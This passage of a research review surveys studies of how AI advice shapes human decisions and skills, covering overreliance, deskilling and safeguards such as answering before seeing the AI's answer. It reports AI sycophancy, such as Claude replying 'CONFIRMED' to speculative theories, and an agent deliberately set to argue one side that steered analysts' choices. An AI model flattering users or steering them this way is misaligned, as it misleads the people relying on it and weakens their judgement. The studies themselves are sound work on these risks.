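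Herdagdelen and colleagues deliberately exaggerated the agent's preferences, so 86% is not an estimate of how often analysts follow an ordinary agent. They also used a single task with invented data. The participants knew the statistical methods but were new to farming, and nearly a third had at most two years' professional experience. The agent might have influenced an agricultural economist who had spent years debating yields much less. The researchers registered their analysis plan publicly, but only after 17 participants had started.

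Agents have preferences even when they aren't assigned a side. KIberblick reports that such an agent chose the same five options in 91% of runs. It may argue for them less forcefully than an agent assigned to do so, but its preferences can still affect the results.

The experiment also gives some reasons to use an agent. Another 11 analysts did the task without AI. Mediafax, a Romanian news agency, reports that they took a median of 90 minutes, compared with 65 for the agent's users, and that six of the 11 made serious methodological errors, compared with three of the agent's 50 users. The 11 had chosen to work without AI and were less experienced on average, so the AI may not explain these differences. Still, an agent could plausibly prevent mistakes while also influencing analysts' choices on questions where experts could reasonably disagree, and a reviewer who looked only for mistakes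 would miss that influence.

### Whether following a good argument is a loss of judgement

TecnoAndroid objects that following a convincing and methodologically sound argument doesn't in itself mean giving up intellectual independence. That is fair for any one analyst. Someone with no view on how to weight farms who accepts a good case for weighting by production is doing what people do whenever they learn from a colleague. If the two options really are equally good, the analyst has little reason to agonise over them.

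The objection is less convincing when applied to the whole group. Every choice had good arguments on both sides, and the analysts' conclusions depended on which side they heard. An analyst who supplied the missing side, or asked for it, would tend to reach the same conclusion whichever side the coin flip selected. In 39% of decisions, participants neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Two equally defensible options can also have very different consequences, such as expanding a programme or ending it.

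Whether an analyst has exercised judgement probably depends on whether they understood the case for the other option. If they did and still preferred the agent's choice, it hardly matters that they used the agent's words. Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open how many participants were persuaded and how many just went along.

The experiment didn't test whether a human colleague who argued for only one side would have been equally persuasive. But copies of the same model mostly share the same preferences, while human colleagues differ. If two analysts each follow the same preference 86% of the time, they make the same choice $0.86^2 + 0.14^2 \approx 76\%$ of the time and match on all four choices about a third of the time. Two analysts who chose at random would match on all four about 6% of the time. Ordinary agents probably have a smaller effect, since they don't argue as hard for one side.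 But a government that saw two research teams reach the same conclusion could easily treat their agreement as independent support when both had used the same adviser, which is correlation neglect on a larger scale.

### Doctors who adjusted poor advice

Experts don't always adopt an adviser's choice. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) studied advice on treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors must decide how much fluid to give and whether to add vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The adviser, which was not a language model, compared each patient with similar past patients and estimated the risk of death under 12 combinations of fluid and vasopressor treatment.

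In the records of 6,928 patients, the AI's recommendations looked better overall than what the doctors had done. But the advantage disappeared in some types of complex cases, such as patients with abnormal signs in several organ systems, where doctors would most want help.

The researchers then gave 228 American critical care doctors up to six complex written cases each. The doctors saw no advice on one case and one of three kinds of advice on the others. Five sepsis experts had already rated every possible treatment.

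| What the doctors saw | Optimal choices | Optimal choices if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 47.1% | |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Doctors who saw a single recommendation scored much higher than the recommendations did on their own. The raw scores suggest synergy, but none of the three kinds of advice produced a statistically significant improvement over no advice. The single recommendation came closest ($p = 0.077$), and it did significantly better than the list of options to avoid.

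The doctors were not especially good at telling good recommendations from bad ones. They chose the exact treatment the AI recommended 26.8% of the time, compared with 8.0% when they hadn't seen the recommendation, and the increase was similar whether the advice was good or poor. When the advice was poor, it helped that doctors tended to choose a treatment one step away, such as slightly more fluid. Those choices were optimal far more often than choices further away. Such small adjustments work only if the best treatment is close to the recommended one.

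A few doctors wrote that the AI made them think harder. One spent longer on the patient because "I felt like someone else was watching over me judging my decision". Others found several conflicting options frustrating. The result goes against the intuition that less direct advice leaves more room for a doctor's own judgement. A single proposal may be easier to criticise than a list.

The sepsis doctors resisted poor advice better than the analysts resisted one-sided advice, but the two experiments aren't directly comparable. The doctors were working in their own specialty, whereas the analysts were new to farming. Experts also rated some treatments better than others, so a doctor could be right to reject the advice. The analysts couldn't have corrected the agent in the same way, because both views it could take were defensible.

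### Giving up the answer "I don't know"

The clearest evidence that AI makes people overconfident comes from questions they couldn't answer well alone. In July 2026, Valerio Capraro, Chiara Marcoccia and Walter Quattrociocchi reported five experiments, with 3,132 participants in total, on people's willingness to say "I don't know". According to IBM's news site, IBM Think, participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline any of them. Some could consult an AI model, and the researchers had chosen the questions because that model almost always got them wrong.

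| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer, first experiment | 36% | 6% |
| Declined to answer, replication | 44% | 3% |
| Answered correctly, across the experiments | 27.5% | 9.2% |

Participants with AI were about a third as accurate as those without it, but more confident. Capraro told IBM Think that confidence rose by a factor of 2.5, while TecnoAndroid reports that it nearly doubled. In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically, and people still became much less willing to withhold an answer.

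When someone should answer depends on what a mistake costs. If a correct answer is worth $r$, a wrong answer costs $c$, declining is worth nothing, and the person has probability $p$ of being right, then answering is worthwhile only if

$$p > \frac{c}{r + c}.$$

With equal rewards and penalties, people should answer when they are more than 50% sure. If the penalty for a wrong answer is nine times the reward for a correct one, as might be true of a risky treatment, they should answer only when they are more than 90% sure.

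AI advice could make people answer more often by raising their estimate of $p$ or by lowering the certainty they require. The researchers suggest that the required certainty fell, but they didn't establish this. Reported confidence rose, which suggests that people's estimates of $p$ went up too.

Participants were more careful when money was at stake. In three of the experiments, they gained money for correct answers, lost money for wrong ones and got nothing for declining to answer. With these incentives, they consulted or followed the AI less and answered more accurately, and in two of the three experiments they also declined more often. Even so, people with AI remained much less likely to say "I don't know" than people without it. The sums were small, so these results may not show how cautious a doctor or investor with far more at stake would be.

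Choosing questions that the AI gets wrong lets these experiments isolate the effect of bad advice. With an ordinary set of questions, correct advice would raise people's accuracy and hide that effect. People in the experiments often didn't notice that the advice was bad and became less cautious anyway.

They can't show whether access to AI makes people less accurate in ordinary use. Suppose that on questions the AI gets right, people with access would answer correctly 90% of the time and people without it would still score 27.5%. If the AI is right on a share $q$ of all questions, access improves average accuracy when

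$$0.9q + 0.092(1 - q) > 0.275,$$

which means that the AI has to be right only about 23% of the time. Most current models would pass that test easily on everyday questions. The 90% is only an assumption, but the calculation shows how little the fall from 27.5% to 9.2% implies about AI advice in general.

The participants may not have been foolish to trust the AI. Someone who has found an AI right about films nine times out of ten has good reason to believe its next answer, and they couldn't have known that the researchers had chosen questions it got wrong. It is more worrying that people rarely declined, because a good adviser, human or AI, would admit to being unsure about an obscure detail.

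### Agreement and flattery

An AI can also make people too sure by agreeing with them. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) take up its connection with people's choices in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, and the basic problem is easy to calculate. Suppose someone is confident to degree $p$ that they are right. The AI agrees with them with probability $a$ if they are right and $b$ if they are wrong. After it agrees, their confidence should be

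$$\frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)b}.$$

A manager might be 60% sure that a plan is good. If an AI agrees with 95% of good plans and 50% of bad ones, its agreement should raise the manager's confidence to 74%. If it agrees with 95% of good plans and 90% of bad ones, its agreement should raise that confidence only to about 61%. A manager who mistakes the second AI for the first will be 13 percentage points too confident, even though the advice may not have changed their choice of plan.

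People don't always respond to agreement like this. In the age-guessing experiment by Kovach and colleagues, agreement hardly changed people's estimates, though a paragraph praising someone's business plan may affect them more than a bare label.

Nor do people always want an adviser that agrees with them. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, had 121 people fill in a questionnaire about their values and then consider eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for one's children. For each dilemma, they saw replies from three AI advisers. Someone who put family first might see these:

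| Adviser | Recommendation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Shares the decision and the reasons | Keep the family time | Being present is how you care for your children |
| Shares only the decision | Keep the family time | You stay free for a bigger job offer later |
| Shares only the reasons | Take the promotion | The extra money will help you care for your children |

When participants picked an adviser, they chose the one that shared their reasons but not their decision 40% of the time. They chose it about 10 percentage points more often than the one that shared only their decision, and 8 points more often than the one that shared both. They may have wanted to hear the other side from someone who cared about the same things.

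Participants became more cautious when the AI had more to do. When they considered the advisers for new tasks, the one that shared both their reasons and their conclusion gained 12.9 percentage points relative to the one that shared only their reasons. The share who wanted no adviser rose from 12% for a consultation to 38% when the AI would act on their behalf. An argument for the other side is useful to someone who is still deciding, but few people would want an agent to act against their decision.

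Park and colleagues measured which adviser people preferred, not whether its advice changed their decisions. They also inferred each person's favoured decision from the questionnaire, so some participants who seemed to welcome disagreement may already have wanted the promotion. Still, the study suggests that people will listen to an unwelcome recommendation if the reasons appeal to their values. An adviser could use this to help someone see what they had missed, or to make a weak case more persuasive.

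### Distorted judgement in ordinary conversations

Anthropic searched about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude's consumer website for ones that might undermine people's judgement. Claude Opus 4.5 filtered out purely technical conversations and rated the rest for three kinds of distortion. The researchers then checked its ratings against human ratings.

| Kind of distortion | Example | Severe potential |
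|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude confirms a user's self-diagnosis of a rare disease without caveats | About 1 in 1,300 conversations |
| Values | Claude tells a user what to put first in a relationship, in place of what they care about | About 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | Claude writes a confrontational message to a partner, which the user might send unchanged | About 1 in 6,000 |

Mild cases of each kind were much more common, occurring in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations. The rates were highest for relationships and lifestyle, followed by society and culture, then health, and were close to zero for software development.

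These figures measure potential for harm, because Anthropic usually couldn't see what people did afterwards or know what they would have believed otherwise. A user who asks for help with a difficult message may know exactly what they want to say but write badly. Small percentages can still mean many people are affected. The Decoder's *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"* reports the paper's estimate that, at ChatGPT's scale of over 800 million weekly users, the same rate would mean about 76,000 conversations a day with severe potential to distort beliefs.

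Users asked Claude "what should I do?" or "am I wrong?" and mostly accepted the answer. Claude wasn't usually pushing them towards a view they had resisted. It most often distorted beliefs through sycophantic agreement, replying "CONFIRMED" or "EXACTLY" to speculative theories. The analysts in the farming experiment had also left many choices to the agent, but those choices were between reasonable options, whereas these users sometimes ended relationships or lost money.

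Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion more favourably than average. Ratings fell below average when users appeared to have acted on distorted value judgements or sent messages that weren't really theirs, and some users wrote things like "I should have listened to my intuition". But users who had adopted false beliefs and appeared to act on them still rated the conversations favourably. People who regret sending a message can see that the advice was bad, but people who have come to believe a conspiracy theory can't see this while they still believe it.

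This makes users' satisfaction a poor measure of good advice, and it may also affect how models learn. Companies often train a language model with a preference model, which scores possible answers by how much people would like them. The Decoder reports that even a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes scored a potentially distorting answer above a better one.

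Among conversations that users rated, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but Anthropic couldn't determine why. People may have become more willing to discuss personal matters with an AI, or better models may have given them fewer ordinary mistakes to complain about, making these conversations a larger share of those rated. Sycophancy had been declining from one generation of models to the next, so sycophancy alone is unlikely to explain the increase.

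## Effects of repeated assistance on skill

Advice can also affect decisions that people later make without it. Suppose a new analyst at the doctors' clinic has to explain each month why patients missed appointments. Working alone, the analyst overlooks a bus strike, gets a strange result, searches the records for the cause and remembers to check for strikes next time. If an AI accounts for the strike from the start, the first report is better and takes less time. But the analyst gets less practice, makes less effort and never has to find and correct the mistake, so the analyst may not notice if the AI later misses a strike.

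Relying on an aid may keep a novice from learning a skill. It may also cause an expert to lose one, which is called *deskilling*. Researchers need different evidence to detect each effect. Suppose a trainee would have improved from 20 to 70 on a test without AI, but improves only to 50 with it. The trainee's scores still rise, so researchers can detect the 20-point shortfall only by comparing them with those of trainees who worked without AI. Testing the same expert before and after a period of AI use can reveal a loss, such as a fall from 70 to 60, provided that nothing else changed in between.

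### Programmers learning an unfamiliar library

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), a randomised study for Anthropic, gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two short tasks with Trio, a Python library (a collection of ready-made code) for programs that do several things at once. None of the participants had used Trio before. All of them had instructions and could search the web, and half could also ask an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could see their code and write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on the ideas they had just used.

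Anthropic reports average quiz scores of 50% for the group with AI and 67% for the group without. The paper gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17. Either gap is unlikely to be chance ($p = 0.01$). The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could easily be chance. All 26 people with AI completed the second task, while four of the 26 without it ran out of time.

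The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. The typical participant with AI ran into one error during the tasks, compared with three for those without it. People without AI also ran into more errors caused by misunderstanding Trio, and had to work out what had gone wrong. Shen and Tamkin think that working through errors helped this group learn more, although the experiment didn't test that explanation separately.

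Screen recordings showed six ways of using the assistant:

| What people did | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had the AI fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
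| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had the AI write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

Weighted by the number of people, the first three rows average 33% and the last three average 69%, which is about the same as the group without AI. So nearly all of the shortfall came from half of the AI users. But participants chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked about concepts may already have been keener or better programmers. The 86% comes from only two people. Copying out the AI's code by hand instead of pasting it didn't noticeably change scores, which suggests that extra time spent typing doesn't help much unless people think about the code.

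The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it didn't measure what participants would remember a month later. They also had less reason to learn Trio than someone who needed it for a job. Shen and Tamkin expect agents that write and run code themselves to leave people with even less to learn from, but they tested only a chat assistant.

### Practice scores and later tests

Students can do well in practice with AI and badly afterwards, as Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, found in Turkish high school maths classes. Nearly a thousand students took part. Some practised with GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT and would give answers. Others used GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model, GPT-4, but gave hints designed by teachers, and a third group had no AI. An early version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports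 these results:

| Assistant | Practice, compared with no AI | Later exam without AI, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base (answers) | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor (hints) | 127% higher | Most of the harm disappeared |

The percentages are relative, so if students without AI averaged 50 marks on the exam, those who had practised with GPT Base would average about 41. Many of them had used it as a "crutch". Students with GPT Tutor more than doubled their marks in practice without a matching gain on the exam, which shows that practice marks can be a poor measure of learning.

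*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) found a similar mismatch using logic puzzles. In the study, 124 adults arranged six objects in order from five clues, first alone, then for 20 minutes with optional help for some groups, then alone again. Each request for help revealed the correct position of one object and deducted a fraction of a point, with a larger deduction for some people than for others. Between the first and last stages, people without help improved by 1.95 correct objects per minute, those with the larger deduction by 1.66 and those with the smaller deduction by 1.32.

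Everyone learned, but people who had to give up little to get help seem to have learned less. The evidence for that difference is weak because it passed only a lenient statistical test. How long people worked on a puzzle before asking for help mattered more than how often they asked. People who used help did worse in the last stage than their assisted scores predicted, while people who hadn't used it did slightly better than predicted. An employer who judged trainees by their assisted work could similarly overestimate what they can do alone.

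AI doesn't always harm learning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. On a test straight afterwards, students who had been allowed to use AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later, they scored 5.1 points higher. Neither group was allowed to use AI on the tests. More of the AI group broke this rule on the first test, but cheating could explain at most about a third of the gain on that test. Contractor and Reyes also averaged 22 estimates from 13 other randomised experiments and found a gain of 0.18 standard deviations. Bastani and colleagues' result for GPT Base, a loss of 0.19, was one of the exceptions.

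How students used the AI again seems to have mattered. Those who had it explain ideas kept their higher test scores and tended to write better later essays. Students who had it write for them produced better essays on the first day, but this advantage was gone a week later.

The students in this experiment had little else to do, and both groups spent about the same time learning, though the AI group wrote less and read more. In ordinary coursework, students can use AI to finish early. Contractor and Reyes cite a study by Strömberg and colleagues (2026), in which AI raised homework scores but lowered exam results, mainly among students who finished unusually quickly with high marks. So AI may help people learn more per hour but still learn less over a year if they spend fewer hours learning.

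### Endoscopists before and after AI

There is much less evidence that experts lose skills they already have. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians in only one study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). Endoscopists use a camera to look inside the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The AI was the same kind of spot-marking software as in the trial by Ladabaum and colleagues, not a language model.

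Four Polish clinics introduced AI assistance for colonoscopies in late 2021 and then switched it on or off depending on the date. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without the AI in the three months before it arrived and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones, a drop of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

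The study was observational and had no comparison group of doctors who never got the AI. Poland also suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, 648 of them without AI. Busier doctors or different patients could have lowered the detection rate. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex but could not adjust for everything that changed.

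On days when the AI was on, detection was 25.3%, which was also below its earlier level, although that difference could be due to chance. Perhaps the doctors' skills had declined so much that the AI couldn't make up for it, or perhaps fewer of the new patients had adenomas.

Doctors with decades of experience are also unlikely to have forgotten in three months what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to an aid become less motivated and less focused without it. If so, the doctors may still have the skill and might recover quickly once they stopped expecting help.

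A Norwegian trial gives some support to that idea. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. They recorded how often the doctors found a polyp, a growth that may or may not be an adenoma, of at least 5 millimetres:

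| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 with up to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Their later rate without AI looks higher than their first, but the gap almost disappeared once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between the doctors. There was therefore no clear sign that these doctors had lost skill or learned from the AI. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp afterwards were somewhere between 24% lower and 12% higher than before. That range excludes a drop as large as the Polish study's best estimate of 31%, though the two studies counted different things.

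Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so any deskilling may be temporary. But their trial had no group that worked without AI throughout, and the less experienced doctors had about 17 months of extra experience by the last stage, which could have hidden a loss of skill. Some of them did fewer than 30 examinations in that stage.

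A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues also found that doctors' detection without AI did not decline. The accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this "a reassuring signal". Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved faster after AI was introduced, while weaker ones showed no significant change. Three years of ordinary experience could again have masked some harm from the AI.

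### Learning what to specify

The stronger evidence is about people who never learn a skill, including future experts. To check an AI's code, the programmers who did badly on the quiz would need the ability to find errors, which they had failed to develop. Anthropic's usage data also showed that people who know their subject get better results from Claude Code. They usually gained that knowledge by doing the work.

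The coordinator who sends trucks to the two camps may know that North's store holds 5,000 meals because 6,000 once arrived and 1,000 had to go back. A successor who has only approved the AI's plans may not know the limit. Hamsa Bastani similarly warns in Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education* that students who use AI as a crutch may not build the basic skills they need to use it well.

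But the work teaches many skills, and stating the problem requires only some of them. The coordinator has to know about the store but doesn't have to be able to calculate the best split of ten trucks by hand. Similarly, Shen and Tamkin expect that as AI writes more code, it will matter less whether programmers remember the exact form of a command, but it will still be important that they understand the design and can find errors.

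### Whether people still need the skill

Some skills are not worth keeping once a reliable tool can do the job. When software took over routine calculations, accountants moved on to giving tax advice. In comments the Science Media Centre collected on the Polish study, one expert summed up this view as "who cares if more cancer is identified". The reply in the same comments was that an unsupervised AI could repeat its own mistakes on a massive scale.

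Whether a loss of unaided skill matters for patients depends partly on how often the tool is available. Suppose AI raises detection by $G$ percentage points above the original rate when it is on, and doctors' detection falls by $L$ points below that rate when it is off. If the AI is on for a share $u$ of examinations, patients benefit overall when

$$uG > (1-u)L.$$

Budzyń and colleagues cite an average gain of 8.1 points across 20 randomised trials. With $G = 8.1$ and their estimate of $L = 6$, the AI has to be on at least 43% of the time to offset the loss. They suspect, however, that doctors in such trials were already doing worse without AI because they had got used to it. If the 8.1 points were a gain over the reduced rate of 22.4%, AI would bring detection to 30.5%, only 2.1 points above the original rate, and would have to be on 74% of the time. In both cases, a hospital that used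 AI for every examination would detect more than it did originally. The Polish clinics would not have, because their detection rate was lower than before even with the AI on.

If the tool is always available and better than the expert, there is little reason to preserve the expert's ability to do the task alone. Preserving it as a check on the tool makes sense only if the expert would catch more mistakes than they introduced, and a doctor checking MAI-DxO's diagnoses might not. For plans, a program such as VAL can do much of the checking.

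The argument is weaker for specification, because even a perfect solver can't allow for a storage limit that nobody has mentioned. Future coordinators could find such limits by visiting the store instead of planning deliveries by hand, or the AI could ask the people who work there. People who use AI may also take on more projects and see the results of more badly stated problems, so they might learn specification faster than their predecessors did. The experiments on programmers, students and endoscopists can't settle this, because they tested whether people could do a task or remember a subject, not whether they could state a new problem.

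Researchers could test whether weaker unaided skills matter when AI is available. They could randomly assign trainees to work with or without AI for a year or two, then give everyone the same current AI and the same unfamiliar problems. Some problems would lack an important constraint, and some of the AI's answers would contain planted errors. If the trainees who had always used AI noticed as many of these faults as the others, their weaker unaided skills would matter only when AI was unavailable. If they noticed fewer, they would have failed to learn something they still needed because they skipped the work that teaches it. Researchers should also test the AI alone, because if it found as many faults as either group, neither group would need the skill for this purpose.

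Data on how people use AI can't replace such a trial. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a pilot in which students scored much higher on assignments with AI available than in supervised exams without it. The assignments and exams also differed in format, timing and stakes, so the gap may have had little to do with AI. A trial that avoided this problem would still take years, and by its end the trainees would probably be using a much better AI than the one they had learned with.

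## Arranging assistance to protect judgement

People using AI now can't wait for such a trial, but they can choose when to look at the AI's answer, how much of it to see and which decisions to hand over completely. Researchers have tested several of these arrangements, mostly to protect against *overreliance*, which means following AI advice when one's own judgement or a check would have been better.

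Making people more suspicious of an AI is easy, but it also leads them to reject good advice. Suppose an AI gets 75 of 100 yes-or-no questions right, and a warning leads people to reject an extra 20% of its wrong answers and an extra 10% of its right ones. They gain five correct decisions and lose seven or eight, so the warning reduces overreliance but also lowers accuracy. With this AI, a safeguard improves accuracy only if the rise in the rejection rate is more than three times as large for wrong answers as for right ones. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, it has to be more than 19 times as large, so safeguards for more accurate AIs have to do more to help people tell good advice from bad.

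### Answering before the AI does

The simplest safeguard is to write down an answer before looking at the AI's. This is meant to reduce anchoring, which probably affected the analysts in the farming experiment because their agent usually answered before they had formed a view.

Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, tested the timing of chatbot help with 393 people. Each participant read documents about pollution in a town, some of them untrustworthy, and wrote an essay recommending what to do. Depending on their condition, participants could use a chatbot based on GPT-4o, which had all the documents, for the first third of the time, the last third, all of it or none of it. Essays earned points for valid arguments, references to the documents and judgements of how far to trust them, and lost points for errors and repetition.

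| Chatbot available | Average score with 10 minutes | Average score with 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 |

With ten minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start did significantly better than people who got it only at the end, but with 30 minutes the order reversed. The reversal as a whole is very unlikely to be due to chance, although no two groups differed significantly at 30 minutes.

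Even with plenty of time, people who worked alone first and then used the chatbot scored no higher than people who never had it. But their essays were less one-sided. The gap between the number of arguments for and against fell from 4.41 to 3.42, while the total number of arguments stayed about the same. People who had the chatbot throughout remembered less of what they had read than people without it. The main drawback of answering first is therefore the time it takes, and someone with ten minutes to decide would probably do better to start with the AI.

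Doctors seem less sensitive to the order. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial with 70 clinicians, an AI gave its diagnosis either before or after the clinician gave theirs. It then summarised where the two agreed and disagreed, with comments on each point. Clinicians averaged 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second, which wasn't a significant difference. Clinicians using their normal resources averaged 75%. The summary may have helped more than the order did, but both groups received it, so the trial can't isolate its effect. The AI alone scored 90%, which wasn't significantly different from either group.

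Recording the first answer also shows what the advice changed. In the *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, clinicians with AI had the right diagnosis among their top three in 57.5% of difficult kidney cases, compared with 37.2% for those without. GPT-5 alone did so in 77.1%. The researchers could also count how often advice turned a correct answer into a wrong one, which was rare. A hospital that kept such records could measure this among its own doctors. It would also have a second opinion that the AI hadn't influenced, which matters because Shi and colleagues found that people's errors resembled the AI's more closely after they had seen its suggestions.

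### Pauses, reasons and hidden assumptions

A *cognitive forcing function* is a step that makes people think before they can continue. Medicine and aviation used such steps long before language models existed, such as checklists and the "diagnostic time-out", in which a doctor has to consider another explanation. With AI, the step might be a delay before the advice appears or a box where the user gives a reason for accepting it.

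In a 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues, cognitive forcing functions reduced overreliance on AI more than explanations of its reasoning did, but people found the most effective ones frustrating or cumbersome. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) reviews that work and extends it to plans written by a language model.

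The 214 participants reviewed AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews. Three of the plans contained a planted error, which carried over into the draft. After a first look, one group only clicked "Proceed". A second group had to choose a step in the plan and identify what the AI must have assumed. A third had to pick the most important step and consider what would happen if it failed, and a fourth did both exercises. Everyone then judged the work again and wrote feedback.

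People who looked for assumptions accepted faulty work significantly less often than people who answered the what-if question, but neither group differed clearly from people who just clicked "Proceed". In an analysis that adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, looking for assumptions cut the odds of accurate feedback by more than half compared with clicking "Proceed".

That analysis has other odd results. It reverses the ranking of the tasks, so people appear to do better on work with errors, and it makes open-minded people look less accurate. All three would make sense if the researchers had accidentally coded right answers as wrong, in which case looking for assumptions helped. It is hard to count the experiment for or against the safeguard without knowing whether this happened. Participants thought doing both exercises was the most helpful, although it didn't measurably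 improve their accuracy.

Interviews with 12 other people give a better reason to ask about assumptions. One interviewee noticed that the AI's plan relied on information nobody had supplied, and another that it favoured one group's interests, which the instructions hadn't asked for. These are faults in the problem specification, which are hard to find by proofreading a fluent draft.

### Checking an answer one already knows

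Someone who has seen the AI's answer may look mainly for reasons to believe it. This is *confirmation bias*, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already thinks. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested two remedies on people who knew that the AI was usually right but sometimes wrong.

In the first study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants made a guess, questioned GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked and answered again. The researchers had collected GPT-3.5's own answers beforehand, and it was right on three of each person's four questions. Half the participants also read an AI-written argument for each of the two possible answers before the conversation.

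Reading both sides made people less willing to follow the AI. The average shift would take someone from 50% confidence in the AI's answer to about 74% if they had read both arguments, and to 83% if they hadn't read them. When the AI was wrong, readers of both arguments were more accurate, though the researchers hadn't planned that comparison.

Overall, the benefit was too small to distinguish from chance. People who read both arguments were 73% accurate and the other group 69%, while the AI alone scored 75%. The readers' stated probabilities were also further from the truth on average, because the other group trusted the AI more and it was usually right. Recchia and colleagues cite a similar experiment by Kenton and colleagues, in which weaker language models did the judging. Debate helped when the AI being judged was wrong but lowered accuracy when it was right.

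The second study gave people more time and different help. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. They saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half also received a list of AI-written questions to investigate, such as the exact meaning of a Lojban word.

The list of suggested questions didn't help. People who had it were right 73% of the time, and those without it 74%. Compared with the others, people with the list moved less towards GPT-4's answer when it was correct but just as far when it was wrong, which is the opposite of what a safeguard should do. Experts judged that only about 40% of the questions were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction. In both groups, doing research made people more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones.

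People with the list did significantly worse in the first wave of the study. The gap disappeared in the second, after the researchers changed the instructions and offered $15 for each correct answer. Ten other people did the research without AI and also averaged 73%. Two of them beat all 106 participants who had seen GPT-4's answers. Ten people are too few for a firm comparison, but the result suggests that a capable person with a search engine may not need the advice.

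Questions probably help more when the person already has the answer. In M R and colleagues' experiment, good questions brought out details of a photograph that participants could see but hadn't mentioned. Recchia and colleagues' list instead directed people to fields they didn't know. Hints can also protect learning, as they did for the Turkish students who used GPT Tutor, but that may be of little use to someone who needs to make a decision today.

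Another option is to show the person a dedicated critic's objections to the AI's answer before they decide. Some participants in the first study acted as critics themselves. Recchia and colleagues examined 72 conversations in which someone reached the right answer after GPT-3.5 gave a wrong one. In 40 of them, the person had drawn out contradictions, pieced together the answer by asking in several ways, or both. This questioning would work less well on an AI that is consistently wrong, and it wouldn't reveal a fact that nobody has mentioned, such as the limit on North's store.

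### Stating how sure the AI is

Advice that always sounds confident gives people no clue when to check it. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested two ways of adding such a clue to a language model's advice. One put the same disclaimer on every answer, like those on commercial chatbots. The other highlighted text that the model had generated with lower confidence.

A fixed disclaimer may make people more careful, but it can't help them decide which answer to doubt. Highlighting the words that the model gave a low probability can, in principle. But a word in a true statement may get a low probability only because there was another likely way to phrase it, and a false statement may be made up of probable words.

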